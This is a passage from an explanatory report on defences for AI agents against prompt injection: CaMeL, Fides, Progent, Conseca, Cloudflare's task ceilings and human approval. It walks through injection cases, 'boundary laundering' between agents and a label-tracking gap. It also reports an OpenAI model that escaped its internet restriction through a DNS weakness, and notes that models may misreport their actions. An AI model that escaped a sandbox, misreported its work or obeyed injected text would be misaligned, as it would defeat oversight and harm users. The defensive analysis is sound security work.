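Limits outside the model can fail too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, reached a public chatbot. As with Copilot, the restriction did not block every route. The model got through using a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

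### What training contributes

Training is still useful. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.5% raises the average number of independent attempts an attacker needs from 20 to 200. If the service blocks a sender after ten attempts, the attacker's overall chance falls from about 40% to about 5%. Training also helps against people who send one crude message to thousands of companies without adapting it.

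A trained model can act on meanings that are hard to write as rules. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks for help with an email to colleagues and pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Because the article is pasted without quotation marks, the request looks like part of the user's message. The model is supposed to notice that the request is out of place and ask the user about it. A permission rule could block the outside address, but it couldn't detect that the user didn't intend the request.

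Permissions also don't ensure that an agent chooses good actions. If a user asks an agent to clean up a mailbox, the agent may need the right to delete messages, which covers both old advertisements and a signed contract. An administrator could remove that right, but could not write a rule that identifies which messages the user will miss. OpenAI wants the model to show the user a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them.

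Let *M* be the set of actions the model proposes and *R* the set of actions that the permissions allow. If code checks every proposal, the agent carries out only

*M* ∩ *R*

Training reduces the number of harmful actions a model will attempt, and permission design reduces the number of actions it can carry out. A harmful action happens only if the model attempts it and its permissions allow it. Training therefore matters most when an agent needs broad permissions, as it does to edit documents or answer varied questions, and least for actions such as payments, where code can check the amount and recipient against an approved order.

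### Consequences for permission design

Designers can start from the NCSC's worst case when deciding on *R*. Before granting a permission, they can imagine a hostile stranger using the tool directly, under the same restrictions as the agent. If the possible loss is unacceptable, a low injection rate doesn't justify the permission.

Software can safely let a model block an action, but should never let the model authorize one that the agent's existing rights don't allow. If the model refuses to send a message, the software can accept the refusal, though some work may be lost. The software should not extend the agent's rights because the model judges a web page trustworthy, for the same reason that the `endorse` tool was unsafe. TechRepublic recommends checking every tool call against the logged-in user's rights, and having a person approve payments, data exports, access changes and destructive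 operations.

The GPT-6.1 tests also matter for record-keeping. If a model can misreport what it has done, its own summary is not a reliable log, so the code that carries out the tool calls should write the log.

OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope lets the model and the surrounding code share the work. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model proposes return flights on set dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, then waits for the user to agree. OpenAI recommends storing the scope as a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus free text for other details.

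Code can enforce the fields by refusing a booking that would take the total above $4,000 or that comes after the deadline. The model has to interpret the free text. If the user asks for a quiet hotel, the model can compare reviews and choose one, and a false review might mislead it into choosing badly. The false review could not make it spend $5,000, provided the booking service checks the record and the model can't edit the record after the user has agreed.

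## CaMeL and Fides, which keep untrusted data away from decisions

A trained model still reads a stranger's instructions in the same context where it chooses its actions. CaMeL and Fides, two research designs from 2025, split the agent so that the model choosing actions normally doesn't see the stranger's text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool runs.

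### Two models instead of one

The idea of splitting the agent comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from someone's latest email, but an email could also contain an order to delete all his mail. His pattern uses two models:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. It never reads untrusted text.
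- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns an answer, such as a summary. It has no tools.

Code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool by name without seeing its contents. If the email contains an order to delete everything, the only model that reads the order cannot delete anything.

This protects the plan but not the data that fills it in. For example, if the plan is to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and mail him a document, someone who can edit the notes can replace his address with their own. The agent will then follow the plan and send the document to the wrong person. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, since the customer could misdirect it by supplying a file name, without changing its instructions.

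### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, was designed to close this gap. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", according to Willison, who welcomed the design partly because it built on his own. It has four parts, described here following Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

1. A planner, the privileged model, sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in Python that carries out the whole task.
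2. A reader, the quarantined model, answers questions about untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value depends on.
4. Security policies, also ordinary code, decide whether each tool call may go ahead, based on the records attached to its arguments.

As an illustration, suppose Dora asks her agent to send Bob the document he asked for in the meeting notes. The planner might write this:

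```python
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
title    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Dora, Bob and a supplier named Carol attended the meeting, and all three can edit the notes. Bob wants a price list that only he and Dora may read. By the last line, the interpreter has these records:

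| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | the shared file | Dora, Bob, Carol |
| `title` | the shared file, through the reader | Dora, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | the file store, using `title` | Dora, Bob |
| `address` | the shared file, through the reader | Dora, Bob, Carol |

If Carol has put her own address in the notes, two policies could stop the email. One requires a recipient's address to come from the user or the company directory, but this address came from a file Carol can edit. The other requires every recipient to have permission to read the attachment, which Carol doesn't have.

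The first policy would also block the email if the notes contained Bob's real address, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from but does not check whether it is correct. A better program would look Bob up in the directory.

Carol could still change the title. If she changed it to the name of the salary file, the second policy would block the email because Bob is not allowed to read salaries. If she changed it to the title of another document that Bob is allowed to read, the policies would allow the email and he would receive the wrong document.

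The second policy also interferes with legitimate requests. People often email a document because the recipient doesn't have access to it yet. In those cases, the system has to refuse or ask Dora to approve the disclosure.

### Capabilities that grant nothing

CaMeL's capabilities differ from the ones Hardy proposed, which carry the right to use a resource. In CaMeL, a capability is metadata attached to a value that records where the value came from and who may read it. Holding the value does not give a program the right to do anything with it. The right to send email, for example, belongs to the email tool, and a policy can use the metadata only as grounds for blocking a message.

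CaMeL is therefore closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed for attacks that capabilities can't stop.

### Labels in Fides

Microsoft's Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Fides attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be "public", "secret" or a list of the people who may read the data.

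When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both sources are trusted, and for lists of readers the rule is

readers of result = readers of first source ∩ readers of second source

A summary based on an internal report for Dora and Bob and on a public web page is therefore untrusted, and only Dora and Bob may read it.

The model's context has labels too, which combine the labels of everything in it. If a tool returns untrusted data while the context is still trusted, Fides puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It leaves trusted fields visible, so the model may see some parts of an email and not others. The model can then do three things with a hidden value:

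- It can pass the value to a tool unseen.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into another hidden variable with the same restrictions.
- It can inspect the value, which makes the whole context untrusted and rules out later actions that require a trusted decision.

The third option works like Abadi and Fournet's history rule, except that Fides lets the model delay or avoid losing rights.

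Costa and colleagues describe two main policies. The first requires an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, to come from a trusted context. The second lets a message go out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. A system can apply these policies differently to different arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message. Dora could then have three emails summarised and sent to a colleague, because nothing in the emails influences who receives the summary.

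A further option limits what the quarantined model can return. If Dora asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the agent must learn something from the email before it can decide what to do:

1. It fetches the emails into a hidden variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the software accepts only true or false.
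3. The planner inspects that answer.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A policy may accept this because the planner has received only one bit from the emails, too little to contain an instruction. The email's author still decides whether a meeting appears in Dora's calendar and what the entry says. That control may be harmless for a calendar, but not for a decision such as releasing a confidential draft. Costa and colleagues left this option out of the version they tested.

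### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, published in 2024 by a team that Debenedetti also led, has become the usual test for these designs. It contains 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Testers place malicious instructions in the data the agent's tools return. Code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

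Costa and colleagues tested Fides with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies, no hidden variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four suites, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with policies 42%, and Fides 50%. Hiding data recovered some of the tasks lost to the policies, but Fides's completion rate was still 34 percentage points below the undefended agent's.

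In return, successful attacks fell from 152 to none, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues considered misjudged or harmless. With its policies switched off, Fides let through 21 attacks because the model could inspect malicious text and continue. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which made them poor evidence for the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. This weakness matters less for Fides, because rewording an attack does not change the label on the text that contains it.

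A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Costa and colleagues also switched the policies off to isolate the effect of hiding data. Fides then completed 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent with o1, and 23.7 points fewer with GPT-4o.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut the number of completed runs by almost half with both models, from 32 to 18 of 48 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the policies on. The suite is small, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

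The same study separates the protection that comes from splitting the agent from the protection that its policies add. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack requires a tool call or a file that the user's task would never involve. If a user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no transfer for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the planned steps could also serve the attacker, so the agent needs checks on the data. Two thirds of a perfect security score on this suite may therefore come from splitting the agent, regardless of how good its policies are.

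### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

A comparison with an undefended agent can make these designs look worse than they are, because companies rarely let an undefended agent take serious actions alone. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that testers should also count how often an agent must ask a person for approval. Most of the team works at Microsoft, and several also built Fides.

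In the Fides tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Fides asked only when a call broke a policy, and needed about 19. The two finished a similar share of tasks with these approvals, but without any, the ordinary agent finished 24% and Fides 50%.

Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, adds to Fides a planner that knows the policies and labels. It finished 59% of tasks without approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs and Dora endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. But she vouches for everything in the email, including anything she overlooked, whereas ten separate requests would give her ten chances to notice a bad one. The researchers assume the user would catch malicious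 requests, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

The designs also take extra time and computing. Costa and colleagues say each question to the quarantined model adds a turn, which increases delay and the amount of text the models process, but they don't say by how much. In a test of web browsing, Prudentia took about as many turns as an undefended agent.

### Machine-checked proofs

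Garby and colleagues also looked for gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. They found that its interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret determines whether the program changes it, but only if the change actually happens. This program, a version of their example, exploits the gap:

```python
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
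```

If the balance exceeds 10,000, the interpreter marks `low` as secret and sets it to false. The line that changes `rich` then does not run, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, no email goes out. The outsider learns something about the balance from whether the email arrives.

An attacker would have trouble using this gap, because the planner writes the program and never reads the attacker's text. The gap makes CaMeL's guarantee incomplete, but it is probably not a practical way to attack the system. The team also found a simpler error that seems more likely to occur by accident. When a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted.

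Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved that every program in the language has a property called noninterference. For integrity, this means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, their trusted results have the same probabilities, apart from runs that never finish. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the proof covers the same interpreter that calls the language model.

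LLMbda allows exceptions through an explicit `endorse` instruction, which an auditor can find in the program. The team built a banking agent whose planner decides what to endorse before the agent reads any outside data. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, and 30 without the right to endorse. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof establishes that the software handles labels correctly, but not that a tool labeled its data correctly.

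### Instructions passed between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents are safe together if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applications over Slack. One agent fetched the applications from a database, and another sent the message. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

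The first agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as data. But the coordinator wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the coordinator as its user, so it read the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction. It then added a step that emailed the details to the outsider. The team calls this "boundary laundering".

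Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads the first, an instruction that may not depend on any tool's output. It can use but not see the second, a set of variables that keep their records when they move between agents.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the rate was 0.2%, and every successful attack involved boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. The team set no policies, so these results come from separating planning from reading, not from checking recipients.

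One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show that better models will make such designs unnecessary. They cite a large competition in which attackers beat every leading model.

The protection also lowers task completion less when the model is better. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points over the five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

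*APPA* (2026) deals with agents that get stuck after reading something restrictive. Before each tool call, the system predicts how the result would change the context's label. If the call would narrow what the agent may do later, the agent must explicitly accept this. The system checks the data again when it arrives, since an outside service may return something that doesn't match its description. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system also uses isolated branches so that work can continue after a policy blocks one route.

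### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Willison's to-do example suits these designs because the agent can add items to a list without the planner reading them. Carrying out the items is much harder, since the planner can't choose the tools until it knows what the items are. Costa and colleagues classed 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

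CaMeL's planner can prepare for some possibilities by writing branches. Untrusted data may then determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't foresee. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to this limit. In several others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued because it didn't check for this.

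Fides can handle more of these tasks by inspecting data, but doing so often leaves it without permission to finish them. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended result, though a user with a genuine bill would see the task fail.

### Labels, policies and other assumptions

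The reliability of labels depends on the information used to assign them. Costa and colleagues labeled a field in AgentDojo's data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but a company has no such list of attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if a transaction looks suspicious. Costa and colleagues labeled the transaction's description as untrusted but its amount as trusted, and the agent changed the password because of a large amount. Someone who sends the user money chooses both, so a stranger could influence the decision without any untrusted text reaching the planner.

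Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. A company has to choose one, and the banking results suggest how much useful work a strict policy can prevent.

An email could still get the quarantined model to give the user an empty or misleading summary without affecting any tool call. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default. That would be a mistake in a product like Copilot, where EchoLeak sent data out through the answer itself, but their design also allows a policy check on answers.

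Neither design prevents every indirect information leak. Fides doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the order of tool calls, and its model leaves out timing and the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept this because full protection would require blocking almost every external action once the agent had read anything secret.

### The part that acts for the user

A program that reads strangers' text seemed unfit to act for its user without restrictions. CaMeL instead gives authority to the program that its planner derives from Dora's request. That program can act for her because no stranger could influence which steps it contains. The model that reads the notes has no authority, and its answers are treated only as evidence of what the notes contain. In Fides, the planner can act for Dora until it inspects something untrusted, after which it can no longer take actions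 that need a trusted decision.

This depends on Dora having written the whole request herself, because the planner would also trust a supplier's letter that she pasted into it. The planner can also misunderstand an honest request or write a program that does more than she asked, and Kolluri and colleagues note that tracking data does not protect against such mistakes. The program must therefore still stay within Dora's permissions and any limits on the task.

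A user can also give authority to whoever controls a document by asking the agent to do whatever the document says. Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent occurred in a task that asked it to pay a bill using instructions in a file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers had encountered the same attack and considered it outside their design's scope. In another banking task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, even though the planner had never read the file. The program had no payment cap or list of approved payees, so any such limit on the damage would have had to come from outside it.

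## Permissions granted for one task, in Progent and Cloudflare's access model

A task grant could supply the limits that CaMeL's banking program lacked, such as a payment cap or a list of approved payees. The designer of a task-grant system has to decide who writes each grant and whether anything the agent reads later can change it.

### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between an agent and its tools. The program compares every tool call with a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the tool's arguments. The program applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

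In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from alice@gmail.com. The list turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account, which has the name "alice". By the time the agent has read those emails, the policy looks roughly like this:

```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject == "TODOs for the week"
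allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction and calls `send_email`, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows that tool. It returns an error message explaining why, and the agent can still post the summary.

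The Slack rule limits who receives the message but not what it contains. Unlike CaMeL and Fides, Progent doesn't track where data came from, so a stranger's email could still distort the summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's written answers and attacks that work within the permissions a task needs, such as text that leads a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another.

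### Letting a model write the policy

Nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request, so Progent gives the job to a language model:

1. The model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a first policy. In the example, this policy allows only the search for the one email.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result might require a change. It makes this decision without seeing the result.
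3. If it decides that a change may be necessary, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions mechanically, looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block.

If the solver finds no such call, then

calls allowed by new policy ⊆ calls allowed by old policy

and the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. Replacing Alice with Bob as the only permitted Slack recipient counts as a widening, although the policy still has one recipient, because messages to Bob were previously blocked.

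In the example, adding the Slack and email-reading tools after the agent has seen the to-do list widens the agent's permissions, while limiting Slack messages to the user's own account narrows them. The injected email might lead the model to propose a rule for `send_email`, but the solver doesn't read the email and would still send the proposal for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer.

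| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Automatic approval is meant to represent a careless user. It still did better than the first policy alone, because most updates narrow the policy. 6% of updates needed approval. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

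Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent probably loses fewer completed tasks than Fides because it enforces less. It allows any call within the policy, even if a stranger's text prompted it.

The 0% result assumes a reviewer who would never grant an unrestricted right to send money or allow a malicious address onto a list of recipients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver detects every such attempt, but someone still has to reject it.

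### Conseca and trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a design in which a model writes the policy using only the user's request, the tool documentation and context that the developer has marked as trusted. The agent reads everything else, including text from strangers, but nothing it reads can change the policy.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to reply to any urgent work emails. Conseca's model is given her username and her colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of her mail. It allows the agent to send email from her account to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids the agent to delete any email. Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check.

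Without this restriction, an email in Alice's inbox could lead the model to write a policy that allows forwarding her mail to a stranger, and code would then enforce that policy. Conseca prevents this without a solver or an approver, provided the developer has chosen the trusted context well. Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted file names, for example, which would be risky on a computer that saves attachments under names chosen by their senders.

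The researchers tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, and none with one that blocked all changes. The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is encouraging but slight, since it involves one planted email and a small set of tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

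Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict which actions to allow if a user asks it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Progent's to-do example is a request of this kind. Progent can complete it by widening the policy partway through, but this means that outside text can prompt the widening.

### A ceiling set at dispatch

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, published a broader proposal, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, in August 2026. Under this proposal, people would write the grants in advance, as templates for recurring kinds of task. For instance, a company would write one template for reconciling accounts and use it for every run.

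When a run starts, the system intersects the template with the rights of whoever started the task and the rights of the agent service, then applies the resource owner's policy. Silverlock calls the result the task's ceiling. The ceiling combines the same four sets that determined what a shopping agent could do on Amazon, but Silverlock also requires that it be fixed before the agent starts work and not raised during the task. An agent that needs more rights has to wait for somebody to authorize a new task.

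The system also checks every request against the ceiling. Software outside the model first assembles and freezes the complete request, including the operation, resource, recipient and any arguments that affect its scope. The access engine checks this frozen copy, and the software then executes it. Without this step, the system might approve a message to one recipient and send it to another. A signed token wouldn't prevent the switch, because the usual proof that accompanies a token covers the address of a web request but not its contents.

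A separate network control limits which destinations the agent's software can reach. If a bug in the tool software lets a forbidden request through, this control may still block it.

### The Trust Ratchet

The ceiling stays the same, but the agent's rights beneath it can shrink through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The policy lists protected events, such as reading a customer database, and the capabilities the task permanently loses at each one.

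When the agent requests protected data, the software holds back the response. It stops old work, closes any affected network connections and waits for every enforcement point to confirm the new limits before it releases the data to the model. If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the agent doesn't get the data.

Abadi and Fournet's history rule removes rights in response to untrusted code. The Trust Ratchet mainly responds to confidential data, which the program might leak, so it works without anyone having to recognise a malicious passage.

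Silverlock illustrates the model with a finance agent that every night fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel.

1. At dispatch, the system sets a ten-minute ceiling. It covers the processor's report, the two ledgers, a way to open support cases with the processor, and a summary to one fixed channel.
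2. The agent requests the report. The system classifies the report as protected, removes access to the processor and its support desk, and then releases the report.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The agent tries to open the case. The original ceiling allowed this, but the ratchet has removed it, so the tool software refuses. The network would also block a direct connection.
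5. The agent posts its summary, which can contain only a status and numerical totals. It has no field for free text.

The injected memo could not leak the account history through any of the controlled routes. But if the model calculates the totals, the memo might still cause it to report that the books balance when they don't.

The example also shows a drawback of the ratchet. The support desk handles exceptions, but the agent can discover most of them only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost access to the desk. A person or a new task has to open the case. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless work along with attacks. The proposed remedy is to review the logs and adjust the template for future runs. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

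This architecture is a proposal from Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network controls it requires. Silverlock reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks, how many tasks it prevents or how much delay it adds. Its parts come from well-regarded older security work, but nobody has yet published evidence that they work well together.

### When several people direct one agent

The ceiling depends on there being one initiating principal, but an agent in a team's chat channel has several. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. The agent summarises a thread using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question.

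| Whose rights the agent uses | Result when Bob asks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's | it may open only what Bob may open | Alice's figures may already be in its context |
| Those the whole team has in common | it can't use the figures | it can't use them for Alice either |
| Those that any member has | it may give Bob the figures | Bob gains Alice's access |

Using any member's rights turns the agent into a confused deputy for the whole team, like the shared agents that NVIDIA's testers found.

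Limiting an agent to the rights that all its users share is safe, but those rights shrink quickly as users are added. If each of ten people can open 90% of a company's folders, and the gaps in their access are unrelated, only about 35% of the folders are open to all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Real colleagues' access overlaps more than this, but adding one contractor with little access could still remove most of what the agent can use.

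The speaker's rights are the natural choice for actions such as deleting a file. They work for reading only if, as with the payroll assistant, the agent keeps each person's context and stored answers separate. Even then, other people may see the answer. If Alice asks about revenue in the shared channel, her rights allow her to see the answer, but Bob can read it too. A careful system would check the rights of everyone who will see the answer, including the person who asked.

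Silverlock does not claim to solve this problem, and suggests either isolating each person's work or accepting the common rights. A better system would label every retrieved item with the people allowed to see it and carry those labels over to summaries and stored answers. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end.

### What human approval adds

A person can supply knowledge of what they meant, which no policy contains. The user in Progent's example knows whether the to-do list is genuine and whether a summary should go to Slack. The user's approval can also widen a grant, because the user has the authority to do so and the model doesn't.

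This works only if people read what they approve. NIST warns that relying too heavily on approvals leads to "consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. Even without an attacker, users learn to click "allow" in the same way when an agent asks too often.

Evidence from programmers, who use agents heavily, supports the warning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a more telling controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6%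 refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Even so, the result would have to be very wrong for a stream of prompts to look like a dependable control.

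*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also suggests this. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger may not be enough to prevent it. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

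Some permission prompts give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

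Companies also can't treat a history of approvals as proof of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that learned permissions from such a record might learn to grant requests that tired people had approved without reading.

Approval works better when people are asked less often and about larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. Zhou and Zhang propose grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Silverlock would ask people to approve templates and a few high-risk actions, each with a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. Progent's solver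 also reduces the number of requests, because a person has to decide only on the small share of policy changes that add permissions.

### Why a grant needs a memory

Even a grant that somebody has read carefully can fail if the system doesn't track how much of it the agent has used. A Progent rule might allow a purchase when the quantity is one, but it checks each call separately, so it would also allow a second purchase. Conseca has the same limitation, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email is harmless while flooding inboxes is not.

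Delegation makes this worse, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of two purchasing agents that each stay within a limit of one and together buy two items. A shared count of the remaining purchases doesn't help if both agents read it before either reduces it, because each will find one purchase left. A database can check and reduce the count in a single command:

```sql
UPDATE grants
SET remaining = remaining - 1
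WHERE task = 'buy-item' AND remaining >= 1;
```

The first agent's command changes the count from one to zero, which reserves the purchase. The second agent's command then has no effect because the count is already zero, so the software refuses to place that agent's order.

A shop may have accepted an order even if the order timed out. If the system then releases the reservation, another agent could buy a second item. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation until the shop confirms what happened. Revoking the grant when the order times out would stop the agent from trying again, but would not show whether the first order had gone through.

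Limits on spending or the number of purchases can miss other kinds of authority. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that may spend $20 on one cloud server with read-only access. The agent orders the right server at the right price, but the server comes with an administrator's credentials. Every payment check passes, yet the agent has far more power than anyone granted. In another example, a task may have one active worker, but the agent enrols four under different names. A spending limit doesn't prevent this because the workers are free. Spending limits can also be misleading after a refund, which restores the money but may not cancel a credential that came with the purchase.

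The proposed remedy is to quarantine any resource the agent acquires, find out what that resource can actually do, and make a second decision about whether the agent may use it. In tests on prepared sequences of events, the reference version accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the checking software and that providers describe their resources accurately.

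### Steps that nobody knows in advance

Task grants suit the nightly reconciliation because the job is the same every night. Many requests to an agent are less predictable. The user in Progent's example never mentioned Slack, and nobody could have known the task required it until the agent opened the email.

When a grant turns out to be too narrow, Zhou and Zhang suggest looking for a different plan before granting anything more. An agent that has to analyse some records might process them on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. The second plan needs permission to disclose the records, and a system that grants exactly what that plan requires would appear to follow least privilege. It would still have granted more than the task needs, because the first plan does the job without any disclosure. Their condition for an acceptable plan is

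permissions the plan requires ⊆ permissions already granted

among plans that would do the work well enough. The agent should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

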